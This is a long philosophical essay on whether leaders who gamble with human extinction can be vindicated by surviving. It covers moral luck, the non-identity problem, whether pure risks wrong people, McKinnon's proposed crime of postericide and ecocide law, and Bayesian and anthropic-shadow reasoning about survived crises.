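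Jill's case needs a different answer, because she knows that the safe drug is not the best. According to Holly Smith, Graham accepts that prescribing it is wrong but considers this far less serious than killing John. A conscientious doctor will not risk a grave wrong to avoid a slight one. Graham thinks that when we say Jill "ought" to choose the safe drug, we are giving practical advice about how to pursue her aims under uncertainty. The devil could use the same "ought" when choosing a plague over an earthquake because the plague would cause more suffering.

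In his book, Graham compares this with prudence. Someone might believe that how well her life goes depends only on how much pleasure and pain it contains. That is a fact independent of her beliefs, but she can still combine her view with a theory of rational choice when she is unsure which option will be more pleasant. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person can't do the same with a theory on which right and wrong depend on the facts.

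Holly Smith objects that Jill's duty doesn't depend on her aims. Even if Jill cared nothing for John, she morally ought to give him the safe drug. Graham later revised his account, so that the advice depends on the aims Jill ideally ought to have. Smith replies that there are many ideals, such as financial and athletic ones, and that only a moral ideal would explain why we think Jill should protect John. Graham's "ought" then looks like a moral one after all. Smith's objection seems right, and it matters for reckless leaders, who could otherwise reply that keeping everyone safe was never among their aims.

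Even if Graham is right, the leaders had no good case for going ahead. Suppose that wealth now is worth 50, that the same wealth in five years is worth 40, and, absurdly, that human extinction is no worse than the −100 in John's case. The launch then has an expected value of 35 (90% of 50, minus 10% of 100), which is less than the 40 from waiting, so a conscientious leader would wait. On a realistic valuation of extinction, the launch looks far worse.

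### Right by luck

On the evidential standard, the two launches were equally wrong. On the belief-based standard, whether they were wrong depends on which of the leaders' beliefs count. The leaders believed the risk was 10%, so if only non-moral beliefs count, they acted wrongly in both civilizations.

Spelman also counts moral beliefs, and holds that an act is obligatory if and only if the agent believes it is morally best. Leaders who sincerely thought it best to launch would then have acted permissibly, even in the civilization where everyone died. Spelman accepts that his view has this sort of implication even for Hitler, if Hitler believed that genocide was best, but denies that this is a good reason to reject the view. Many readers will strongly disagree. But even on Spelman's view the outcome makes no difference, so the survivors' leaders cannot appeal to their success.

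The generation that gambled can appeal to the good result only on the factual standard. If what matters is how things turned out, they may have acted rightly, since waiting would only have delayed the same wealth. One difficulty is that not everyone who judges by the facts looks only at results. Graham, for instance, says that if you take someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake, you violate the owner's right on the factual standard. Someone with a similar view might hold that people have a right not to be exposed to a 10% risk of death over their objections, in which case the launch was wrong however well it went.

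The other difficulty is that the outcome depended on a chance event. Suppose nothing settled beforehand whether the event would occur. The facts on the morning of the launch then included a real 10% chance of extinction, and an adviser who knew all of them would still have told the leaders to wait. We can call the launch right only if we count what happened later, as consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results do. But the leaders could not have learned that their choice was right by investigating more carefully, because the outcome was not yet settled.

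Suppose we set both difficulties aside and agree that the survivors' leaders acted rightly. They are then in much the same position as the person who threw away the poisoned sweet. The Philosophers' Magazine says that this person still deserves criticism for being selfish. Graham would likewise blame Chen for leaving the light off, even though that would save twenty lives. The leaders can be blameworthy for knowingly running a terrible risk for a poor reason, even if the facts made their choice the right one.

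Graham argues that when conscientious people wonder whether an action would be wrong, they are asking one question, and the dispute is about what determines the answer. He therefore resists saying that the launch was right in one sense and wrong in another. His argument may not rule out other uses of the word "right", but it helps to show that the leaders needed to know before the launch whether to go ahead, which "It will be right if it works" would not have told them.

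### Gauguin in Tahiti

Nagel wrote his essay on moral luck as a reply to one by Bernard Williams, who argued that some choices can be justified only by how they turn out. Williams's example is a painter, based only loosely on the real Gauguin, who leaves his family to live and paint in Tahiti. He can't know beforehand whether he will become a great artist. Williams thought that only success could justify his choice, if anything could. He doubted that any sensible rule could justify it in advance, because a rule that let people desert their families if they were convinced of their own genius would also let many bad painters do so.

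Gauguin could fail in two ways, both partly matters of luck, but Williams thought that only one would show that he had been wrong to go. If an injury on the voyage left him unable to paint, his family would have suffered for nothing, but this would not show that the choice was unjustified, since he would never find out whether he could have done what he set out to do. If he reached Tahiti, worked for years and turned out to lack the gift, the failure would be internal to the project, and it would show that he had been wrong.

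Williams also conceded that success might not justify Gauguin to the people he hurt. His wife and children would not have to drop their complaint because he had painted great pictures. Success does change how Gauguin himself can look back on his choice. He judges it from within a life that gets much of its meaning from painting, so he can't wholeheartedly wish that he had stayed at home. Nagel answered that if Gauguin still can't justify himself to others, this shows only that his deepest feelings about his life need not be moral ones.

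The surviving civilization resembles Gauguin in some ways. Its leaders took a great risk with other people's lives, something valuable came of it, and the people who now enjoy the wealth may be unable to wish it didn't exist. The leaders have a better case than Gauguin in one respect, because nobody died in the successful launch, whereas his family loses a husband and father whether or not he paints well.

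But Gauguin's success showed that he had the talent he was betting on, which no one could be sure of when he left. A painter without it would have failed. The survivors' successful launch was more like a lottery win. It didn't show that their leaders had any special ability, since the leaders in the other civilization had the same abilities and the same project, and they killed everyone.

Williams's distinction is also hard to apply to the failed launch. An asteroid that struck the week after a harmless launch would clearly be an accident from outside, like the injury on the voyage. When the project itself kills everyone, the failure looks internal, because it comes from what the leaders built. Yet it happened by chance, and had nothing to do with their skill or with whether the project was worth pursuing. On Williams's view, the failure shows that the leaders who destroyed humanity were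 wrong to launch if it was internal, but not if it was an accident. Either answer looks strange, because a risk that everyone already knew about made the launch wrong in both civilizations.

Gauguin could also say that he would never have painted those pictures if he hadn't left when he did. The leaders, however, had a safer way to get the same wealth and gambled to get it sooner. Nobody would think better of Gauguin if he had abandoned his family to finish his paintings five years earlier.

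Finally, a Gauguin who fails lives to regret his choice, but only the survivors of a gamble with extinction can look back on it for long. If hindsight could justify the gamble, their leaders could have predicted before the launch that any hindsight would be favourable. Survivors of a bad gamble would have the same justification as survivors of a good one, so hindsight can't be used to tell the two apart.

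### People who owe their lives to the gamble

The new wealth that follows the launch changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed if the leaders had waited. Philosophers call the puzzles this creates the non-identity problem. One is whether these people can condemn a choice without which they would never have lived.

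R. Jay Wallace's *The View from Here* (2013) gives a reason to doubt it. In an example he takes from Parfit, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a baby, though she ought to have waited until she could give a child a better start. Years later she loves her son and is glad, without reservation, that he exists. Wallace argues that she has to affirm whatever was necessary for his existence, including her decision to have a child so young, because she can't consistently be glad, all things considered, that he exists and also wish, all things considered, that she had waited.

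People who are glad of their own lives are in a similar position. Wallace thinks that many of them have built worthwhile lives on unjust inequalities, and that by affirming those lives they commit themselves to affirming the injustice too. The problem grows as they look further back, because nobody alive today would have been born without a long series of wars, conquests and other crimes. Wallace thinks that people find themselves affirming what does not deserve to be affirmed. He regards this as an uncomfortable feature of human life, and he does not conclude that the injustices and crimes were acceptable.

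By this argument, the descendants could not wholly regret the launch. But Wallace distinguishes being unable to regret a decision from having a justification for it. The girl's decision was a mistake when she made it, and her love for her son doesn't change that. He also uses "regret" in a strong sense, to mean a settled wish that the thing had never happened. Someone who lacks that wish can still feel pain about what was done, or agent-regret if she did it herself. So the descendants could consistently say that the leaders acted terribly and that they themselves can't wish the launch had never happened.

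They may not even have to go that far. Wallace's argument requires them to be glad of their lives unconditionally, so that they prefer the actual course of history to any in which they don't exist. Not everyone is glad in that way. A woman whose grandparents met as refugees may enjoy her life and still think it would have been better if the war had never happened, even knowing that she would then not have been born. It is harder to think this about one's own child, which may be why Wallace's case of the young mother is so persuasive.

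The descendants can also wish that the launch had been safe without wishing that they had never existed. They owe their existence to its timing, not to the chance that it would kill everyone. A harmless launch on the same morning could have led to the same marriages and the same children. But their leaders could only launch with the risk or wait five years, so this wish does not settle how the descendants should feel about the choice that the leaders actually had.

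Their gladness is poor evidence about that choice. If the leaders had waited, different people would have been born, who would have been just as rich a few years later and presumably just as glad to be alive. By Wallace's reasoning, those people would have been committed to affirming the decision to wait. People born after either choice would have had the same reason to be thankful for it, unless the launch had caused human extinction and no one had been born afterwards.

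A historian born a century after the launch could therefore write that the leaders ought to have waited, even though she would never have been born if they had. Her readers could fairly ask whether she wishes they had waited, and she might be unsure, or might admit that she does not. But if her own government proposed another such project, with the same odds and a safer version five years away, she could consistently oppose it, since her own birth no longer depends on what anyone decides.

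## Whether a risk that never materialises wrongs anyone

The leaders of the surviving civilization risked eight billion lives, but the gamble killed no one. If they wronged people by imposing that risk, we should be able to say whom they wronged and how. To wrong someone is to treat her in a way that gives her a complaint of her own, and people can behave badly without doing that. A man who spends an evening wishing his neighbour dead may be a worse man for it, but he has probably not wronged her.

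In the paired case, some people have an obvious complaint because they knew about the launch and objected to it, and many must have been terrified. Fear is a harm even when the danger passes. To see whether the risk alone wrongs anyone, we need a case without these effects.

Suppose a few ministers secretly run the project one night while everyone else is asleep, with the same 10% chance of killing everyone. The catastrophe doesn't happen, but the machine doesn't produce any wealth either, so the ministers dismantle it, burn the records and never tell anyone. Everyone else lives exactly as they would have if the ministers had not run the project.

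Philosophers call a risk that never results in harm a pure risk. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) discusses a friend who, for his own amusement, plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire and you never find out. Most people would say that your friend wronged you, and they would presumably say the same of ministers who gamble with human extinction, even if everyone survives, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

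### Whether the risk is itself a harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that a risk of harm is itself a harm. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe (2021) explains her view that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that exposing them to one damages that interest, because it thwarts their preference and so leaves them worse off. If she is right, the ministers harmed eight billion people that night, and the survivors' leaders in the paired case can't say that their launch hurt nobody.

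Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is a harm. On his view, an event harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she was before, and the sleepers have lost nothing when they wake up. He discusses Hotson v East Berkshire, in which a boy injured his hip in a fall and the hospital missed the injury for several days. The trial judge found that the delay had deprived him of a 25% chance of a good recovery and awarded him a quarter of the full damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award in 1987. The 25% may have measured only the doctors' uncertainty, because the fall had either left enough blood vessels for the joint to heal or it had not.

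The ministers' 10% may be different, if nothing settled beforehand whether the chance event would occur. But Rowe thinks that even a real chance of death doesn't harm anyone by itself. In a case he calls Deadly Bingo, Beth aims a gun at Adam, who is unaware of it. She connects the gun to a lottery machine with twenty balls, so that it will fire if number 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk before Beth turns the machine on, and once a ball is out he has either been shot or escaped. Suppose a perfect predictor foresees that number 13 will not come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine, so Rowe concludes that the risk isn't harming Adam.

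This works less well against the ministers' project. If the result really was open, no predictor could have known it, and a guardian of the sleepers' interests would have sacrificed a great deal to prevent the launch. But the next morning the guardian would find nothing to put right. If the ministers had secretly caused everyone an hour of pain, the guardian could say that eight billion lives had gone slightly worse, but that is much harder to say about a night of danger that nobody noticed.

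Rowe also considers risks that exist only relative to a person's evidence. Beth loads what she takes to be one live bullet into a six-chamber revolver, aims at Adam and pulls the trigger, but the bullet is a blank. She thinks she has a one-in-six chance of killing him, when in fact he is in no danger. Her belief can't set back his interests, yet she still wrongs him. Rowe concludes that a risk can wrong someone without harming him, though the wrong is less serious because there is no harm. By this reasoning, the ministers would have wronged everyone even if their scientists had been mistaken and the machine could never have killed anybody.

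In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou acknowledges that the dominant view is against Finkelstein, but argues that people exposed to risks they don't want can suffer harm. The argument has some force, since a woman whose husband deceives her for years may be worse off even if she never finds out, and people may care in the same way about not having their lives gambled with. But if the harm lies in going against what people want, the ministers did not harm those who would gladly have taken the bet. The ministers surely wronged newborn babies, yet it is hard to see how they harmed them on this account, since babies have no wishes on the subject.

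### Lives in other people's hands

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on someone can wrong her by reducing her autonomy, her ability to shape her own life. Following Joseph Raz, he holds that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. If somebody lays a trap on a path, walking that way is no longer a safe option, even for people who never learn of the trap. Oberdiek accepts that some risks are too remote to matter in this way, since a trap deep in a forest makes no difference to someone who spends her working life in a city.

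A reviewer on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, was willing to assume that autonomy is valuable but doubted that a risk reduces it if the victim doesn't know about the risk and it never leads to harm. The secret gamble makes this objection stronger. For one night, the ministers made every option unsafe, even staying in bed. But every option was equally dangerous, so the risk gave nobody a reason to choose differently, and it was gone by morning. Oberdiek's account fits lasting dangers better. People who live for decades with a real chance of nuclear war can't choose a safe life anywhere, and some might have planned their lives differently without that danger.

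Oberdiek also says that people who endanger others act as if they had authority over those people's lives. Rahul Kumar similarly says that a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian has taken her life in his hands without justification. She was entitled to expect drivers to keep the danger within limits she could reasonably accept, and he did not.

Maheshwari and Nyholm think such accounts don't explain why it is wrong to take control of someone else's safety. They draw their explanation from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it can't control it, so its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Maheshwari and Nyholm see such domination in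 Arizona, where technology companies tested self-driving cars on public streets without asking residents, and in San Francisco, where contractors didn't tell janitors that people with the coronavirus had used the offices they were sent to clean. On this view, the residents and janitors had a complaint whether or not they were harmed.

This account deals with secrecy better than Finkelstein's or Oberdiek's, which have to explain how a danger could affect people who knew nothing about it. For Maheshwari and Nyholm, the secrecy makes things worse because nobody could object beforehand or hold the ministers to account afterwards. They also count the lack of an exit as a mark of domination, and the sleepers could not have escaped a danger to the whole planet.

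But if unchecked power is enough for domination, the ministers were already dominating everyone before they switched the machine on, and would have been even if they had decided not to. Maheshwari and Nyholm can say that using the power made the domination worse, but their account is still better at explaining why no small group should be able to start such a project than at explaining what this group did wrong by starting it.

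Maheshwari and Nyholm also say little about the odds. They allow that domination comes in degrees, but the degree depends mainly on how much control people lack and how important the affected options are. A secret project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would be just as far outside everyone's control as one with a 10% chance. We would need some other standard, such as expected deaths, to explain why the 10% project was so much worse. They would not object to adding one. They point out that people who throw a frisbee in a park put strangers at slight risk without asking them, and suggest that the benefits of allowing such games can outweigh this slight domination.

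Children are another difficulty, since Pettit's theory is about how adults should treat one another. If the civilization were like ours, about two billion of the sleepers would be children. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that endangering a child can be wrong for a different reason, such as a failure of care. But it would be odd if a single act by the ministers wronged parents and their children in entirely different ways. Kumar's account seems to cover both more easily, because children are as entitled as adults to have other people keep the dangers they create within acceptable limits. The ministers owed everyone that much care, but they staked everyone's lives for money. Domination can then explain why doing so in secret was worse.

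Nobody can have a right against every risk, because each car journey would then violate the rights of everyone near the road. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests that we can solve this and related puzzles by distinguishing how probable a harm is from how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. If a careful driver kills someone, something has gone wrong that needs an explanation, such as brake failure. If the ministers had killed everyone, nothing abnormal would have needed explaining, because about one launch in ten ends that way. The risk they imposed was therefore serious in both senses.

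### People born afterwards

It is less clear that the ministers wronged anyone born after that night. The secret gamble left no trace, so the children born later were the same ones who would have been born if the ministers had refused to run the project. They were never in danger of dying from the gamble, because they didn't exist yet. In a sense they did face a one-in-ten chance of never being born. But a couple who decide against having a child don't wrong the child they might have had, and if the gamble had failed, none of these children would have existed to complain.

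The non-identity problem returns in the paired case, where the new wealth changed who was born. Suppose the launch also left behind buried machinery with a 10% chance of killing everyone two centuries later. The people alive then have good lives, but they are in danger, and they blame the leaders. Normally, an act harms someone if it makes her worse off than she would have been otherwise. If the leaders had waited for the safer version, though, none of these people would have existed. The launch did not make any of them worse off, so none of them seems to have a complaint. Yet it would be very strange if the leaders could leave the machinery behind with a clear conscience merely because their project also changed when people had children.

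One response is that an act can be wrong because it makes the world worse, even if it is worse for no one in particular. Another, from Kumar, is that someone can have a complaint without ending up worse off, since the drunk driver wrongs the pedestrian he misses. The driver owes care to whoever happens to be on the road. Similarly, the leaders owed care to whoever would be alive in two hundred years, even though their choice helped determine who that would be.

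Critics can answer that the two cases differ. The pedestrian would have been better off if the driver had never reached her street, because she would have avoided the risk. The people living above the machinery could not have had safer lives, since their only alternative was never to exist. This difference is real, but it would matter only if a complaint required that the victim could have had a better life. If Rowe and Kumar are right about pure risks, a complaint can rest instead on how someone treated the victim.

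Neither response gives a complaint to the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Parfit still thought their absence would be an enormous loss. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, partly because of everything future people might experience and discover.

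Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), connects this loss to people who are already alive. He imagines you knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your own death. Your life would be no shorter, but Scheffler thinks you would lose interest in a great deal, from finding a cure for cancer to everyday pleasures. If he is right, much of what people value in their own lives depends on others living after them. The ministers gambled with that as well, and the sleepers can complain on their own behalf.

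### A crime that needs no injury

The sleepers would have trouble suing the ministers even if they found out. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023; a different Perry) points out that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, under which people sue for injuries. If a pure risk isn't a harm, there is nothing to compensate. Criminal law is less restrictive, and punishes drunk driving even when no one is hurt.

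McKinnon's proposed crime of postericide would likewise require no injury. She defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". In her sense, humanity is near extinction when an extinction mechanism is at work, meaning something that will wipe people out if it continues. Population size alone doesn't determine whether humanity is near extinction. A few thousand people might be secure if they could reproduce reliably, while eight billion would be near extinction if a particle collider were about to create a black hole.

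Postericide requires conduct of a type that creates an extinction mechanism or makes an existing one worse. Prosecutors would not have to show that the defendant's own conduct could have caused extinction. Similarly, a driver with too much alcohol in his blood is guilty even if he was driving safely, because the law rests on evidence about drunk driving in general. So the ministers could not defend themselves by showing afterwards that their machine had been harmless, provided that launching such machines is generally dangerous.

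The mental element of postericide is intention or recklessness. McKinnon follows the legal philosopher Antony Duff in saying that setting out to put people in danger is an attack on them, while recklessly doing so for another purpose is endangerment. The ministers wanted money and hoped that nobody would die, so they endangered everyone rather than attacking them. Nobody would ever arrest them for it, but they committed postericide if they knew that the risk was impermissible, as her definition requires.

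McKinnon bases the crime on human security, which she thinks the law already has reason to protect, rather than on how bad human extinction would be. She doubts that international criminal law exists to protect, for example, the future growth of knowledge or the value of humanity in itself. Human security, understood broadly, includes food, health and a basic income as well as freedom from violence. It also has to last, because being safe now is worth little to people who can't count on staying safe.

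McKinnon prefers to treat security as a public good, which people enjoy together when someone reduces a general threat, rather than as a right that each individual has a duty to respect. If most people freely decided not to have children, humanity would be near extinction within a century. If security were a right of that kind, each of them would have violated everyone's right to it, including their own, which McKinnon finds hard to believe.

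Human security is a slightly awkward reason for punishing the ministers, since their gamble killed no one and did not even disrupt daily life. McKinnon could reply that the sleepers were not secure if their lives depended on luck that night. She could also point out that an offence need not damage what the law protects. A drunk driver on an empty road, for example, breaks a rule that makes journeys safer even though he endangers no one else.

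McKinnon finds the closest precedent for an international crime of endangerment in torture, which is a crime whatever results from it. She notes that every existing international offence requires intention, so one that required only recklessness would be new. She finds better models in national laws. In the United States, for example, recklessness is enough to make someone guilty of carrying a concealed weapon.

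It is also unclear whether international courts should try such a crime. The philosopher Larry May holds that crimes against humanity usually target people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority, but the ministers endangered everyone. McKinnon finds this part of May's theory weak, and it would be perverse if the law didn't cover killing everybody because no group was singled out. She prefers theories that focus on widespread violations of basic rights, or on what human beings owe one another as members of a single community.

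The idea of a single community also suggests two groups whom the crime might wrong. The guilty might have to answer to future people, as later members of the same community, or to people alive now, who are owed secure institutions that they can pass on. Answering to people alive now avoids the non-identity problem, because they do not owe their existence to the gamble.

### Ecocide

Ecocide is the nearest thing to postericide that governments are considering. An expert panel proposed a definition in 2021, which The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* reproduces. The definition covers "unlawful or wanton acts" by people who know there is a substantial likelihood that they will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. An act can qualify even if the damage never happens. The panel defined "wanton" partly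 by comparing the damage with the expected benefits, so a court might have to decide whether a risk was worth taking.

Ecocide would be a poor substitute for postericide. A 10% chance might not count as the substantial likelihood that ecocide requires. A project that killed every human being would be the worst thing anyone had ever done, but it might not count as damage to the environment if it left the forests and oceans intact.

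Ecocide is not yet an international crime. Vanuatu called on other countries to consider the idea in 2019, and formally proposed it with Fiji and Samoa in September 2024. Their proposal would add ecocide to the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), as a fifth crime beside genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported the proposal. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024) lists it alongside proposals from six other countries. The programme for the British International Studies Association's *The Politics of Ecocide after the Rome Statute* (2026) shows that the proposal was still under negotiation when academics met to discuss it in June 2026. Some national parliaments have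 moved faster, and PINA, a Pacific news service, described a wave of new national and regional ecocide legislation.

### Whom a court could convict

Killean and colleagues note worries that the definition of ecocide is too broad and too vague. Postericide has a worse problem of this kind. Legislators can set a blood alcohol limit because they know how often drivers kill people at different levels, but nobody has comparable figures for projects that might cause human extinction. McKinnon relies on Shue's conditions, which require a danger to pass some minimum likelihood but don't specify it. The ministers, who believed the 10% figure, would be well above any sensible limit. But a company whose experts disagreed about whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a million could not tell whether it was committing a crime, and people should be able to find that out before they act.

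A court would also have to pick out guilty individuals. This is easy in the secret gamble, where a few ministers made the decision in one night. McKinnon imagines a more realistic case. An oil company quietly pays for research into cooling the planet with reflective particles, and years later desperate governments pay the company to release them. The particles hide the warming for decades while greenhouse gases keep building up, until a financial crash bankrupts the company and the releases stop. Temperatures then soar. The researchers, the company's directors, the governments that hired it and the people who went on burning fossil fuels all played a part, and many of them would be dead. McKinnon leaves open who is at fault. International courts usually hear cases about orders to commit atrocities, but most of the people involved here might truthfully say that they were trying to prevent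 a disaster.

Enforcement may be the hardest problem, because the governments best able to endanger humanity are also the hardest to prosecute. NYU Undergraduate Law Review's *Filling the Gap* doubts what the International Criminal Court could do about ecocide, partly because major powers don't belong to it. The United States, Russia and China, which hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, are not members. Even among members, adding a crime takes a two-thirds majority, and countries then have to ratify it. A member that doesn't accept the new crime can keep its own citizens from being tried for it. This process can be slow. The American Society of International Law reported in 2025 that only 49 of the court's 125 members had ratified the amendments on the crime of aggression, and that the court had never opened an investigation into it.

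McKinnon thinks trials can be worthwhile partly because they express humanity's horror at what someone has done. A law against postericide could express a little of that horror even without trials, by making it harder for leaders to describe a gamble with everyone's lives as an ordinary policy decision. But she concedes that such a law might make international law even more fragile, or drive the people it threatens to try hard to hide what they are doing. They would then have a motive to gamble as the ministers did, at night and without asking the scientists who might have stopped them.

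## What survival shows about how large the risk was

The leaders in the paired case knew that their project had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Real leaders rarely know the odds so well. If nothing goes wrong, they can say that the danger was never great and that their critics were alarmists.

The leaders in the paired case can't use this defence, because people can learn how large a risk was from surviving it only if they were unsure of its size. Someone who rolls a fair ten-sided die and avoids a 1 has not learned that the chance of a 1 was less than one in ten.

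### Five survived crises

Suppose a civilization goes through a series of crises, any of which might wipe it out. Its historians think the risk is either 1% or 30% per crisis, and consider the two equally likely. Five crises pass and everyone is still alive. The chance of surviving all five is 95% if the risk is 1% (0.99<sup>5</sup>), but only 17% if it is 30% (0.7<sup>5</sup>). Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the higher figure is right:

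(0.5 × 0.168) / (0.5 × 0.168 + 0.5 × 0.951) ≈ 0.15

The historians should therefore lower it from 50% to 15%. The risk they expect in the next crisis falls from 15.5% to about 5.4%.

So survivors are right that their survival is some evidence of a low risk, but it doesn't show that the risk was "never great". There is still a 15% chance that each crisis carried a 30% risk, in which case they were five times as likely to die in one of the crises as to live through them all.

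How much we can learn from survival also depends on which risks we are comparing. If the historians had been undecided between 1% and 10%, they would have needed about 18 survived crises to become as confident of the lower figure. With one in a thousand and one in a million, they would have learned almost nothing from five. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the first eighty years after Nagasaki would have been under 2%. At 3% it would have been 9%, and at 1% it would have been 45%. The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 5%, but we can't use it to tell 1% from something far smaller.

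What people learn by surviving can affect how we should judge their next gamble. A leader who provoked the first crisis ran a risk of 15.5% on the evidence then available. By the fifth crisis, after four survivals, that figure had fallen to 6.8%, so a leader who provoked it for the same reasons was somewhat less reckless. The later evidence doesn't make the first leader any less reckless, because it wasn't available at the time.

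### Histories that leave no historians

Some writers think the historians should have stayed at 50%. If any of the crises had killed everyone, there would have been no historians to notice, so they were bound to find that humanity had survived all five, whichever figure was right. The online essay *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes the same argument against people who point out that earlier predictions of doom have failed, since nobody could have been around to see such a prediction come true.

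In the best-known academic version of this argument, *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that when scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars from how often these have happened, they systematically underestimate the kinds that leave no observers. The "shadow" is the gap in the record where nobody could have survived to observe such a disaster.

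In one example from Ćirković and colleagues, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a hundred worlds, fifty have no eruption in a given period, five have one and survive, and forty-five are destroyed. Only five of the fifty-five surviving worlds, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their records, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. If every eruption killed everyone, survivors would find no eruptions in their records, however common eruptions were. For such disasters, Ćirković and colleagues thought people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

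Max Tegmark and Bostrom had made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long can't by itself rule out that a typical region of space is sterilized every thousand years. So they estimated the risk from when habitable planets formed, rather than from the Earth's survival.

### The case against the shadow

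The arithmetic in the eruption example is correct, but it may not mean that survivors should raise their estimates. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the example leaves out half of the evidence. Surviving for many periods is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Given that people have survived, their records do point to a true eruption rate higher than the recorded one. These two effects cancel out, so the recorded rate is a fair guide if the record is long enough.

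The cancellation is easier to see with the five crises. Suppose a thousand civilizations face a 1% risk in each crisis and another thousand face 30%. After five crises, about 951 of the lower-risk civilizations and 168 of the higher-risk ones are left. Historians in all 1,119 find the same record of survival, but only 168, or 15%, live in higher-risk civilizations. Historians who still put their chance of being in the higher-risk group at 50% would be ignoring how many of its civilizations had disappeared.

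Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can reply that this argument assumes some civilizations are safe and others dangerous. Perhaps all of them face the same risk and nobody knows what it is. If there are enough civilizations, some will survive whether the risk is 1% or 30%, so it is no surprise that historians exist somewhere.

Thomas also answers this, using the example of Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger. Jill could have watched everyone on Earth die, so nobody doubts that she learns something from their survival. In the case of the five crises, she should lower the probability she gives the 30% figure to 15%. Now suppose that she and Jack share everything they know about the Earth's history. They then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could bear on the size of the risk. So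 if Jill should lower her probability to 15%, Jack should do the same.

He also argues that evidence can be informative even when someone could not have had different evidence. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones, which would have slipped through. But if she knows somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught one.

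*Against Anthropic Shadow*, another online essay, makes the point with a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand, but you don't know which you have. You pull the trigger and survive. Most people would keep the same gun for the next round. Keeping it gives you about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while switching gives you about one in a thousand, because it guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun. If you could learn nothing from surviving, because you could not have observed anything else, you should be indifferent between keeping the gun and switching.

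Jonas Moss, who commented on that essay, at first defended the view that you learn nothing about the gun by surviving a shot. The essay does find one set of assumptions under which the shadow exists. There must be a very large number of inhabited planets, and you must reason as if you were a random member of the observers living at the same point in their planets' histories as you are in yours. If you reason instead as a random member of everyone who ever lives on those planets, the result changes, and you face the "doomsday argument", the much-disputed claim that people should expect humanity to end fairly soon because they would otherwise be living surprisingly early in its history. It is hard to say why either group should be the right one.

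Thomas would rather not let ordinary reasoning about chances depend on such puzzles. He applied his analysis to a 2019 study by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who estimated the natural risk of human extinction from our species' roughly 200,000-year history. That record supports an annual risk of one in a hundred million about a million times more strongly than a risk of seven in a hundred thousand. They tested whether observation selection might undermine this estimate, since a species may take a long time to produce anyone able to study the past. Thomas replies that the species would still have had to survive that long, which is itself evidence that the risk was low.

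The dispute over the anthropic shadow isn't settled, because philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. But the critics have the better case, and 15% is the figure to use for the five crises. Even if the shadow were real, it wouldn't help survivors excuse their leaders, because their survival would then give them no reason to think the risk was small.

### Near misses

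Survival alone is crude evidence, since it shows only that a crisis didn't kill everyone. We can learn much more from what happened during the crisis. Suppose that extinction requires an early failure, such as a false alarm that reaches the officers who can launch missiles, and that people correct half of these failures in time. The corrected failures are near misses. If the risk of extinction is 1%, early failures happen in 2% of crises, and if it is 30%, they happen in 60%.

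The historians open the archives and count the near misses in the five crises that humanity survived. The table gives the probability they should then assign to the claim that the 30% figure is correct. The right-hand column is for historians who accept the anthropic shadow and so draw no conclusion from survival itself.

| Near misses in five crises | Ordinary updating | Ignoring survival itself |
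|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6% |
| One | 45% | 82% |
| Two | 98% | 99.7% |

Five survivals alone left a 15% probability that the risk was 30%. Finding no near misses in the archives would lower that probability much further, while finding two would undo all the reassurance that survival gave. With none or two, the two sides in the dispute over the anthropic shadow nearly agree, because historians could live to read about near misses under either risk figure, but would find many more of them if the risk was 30%. With one, the two sides stay about as far apart as they were before.

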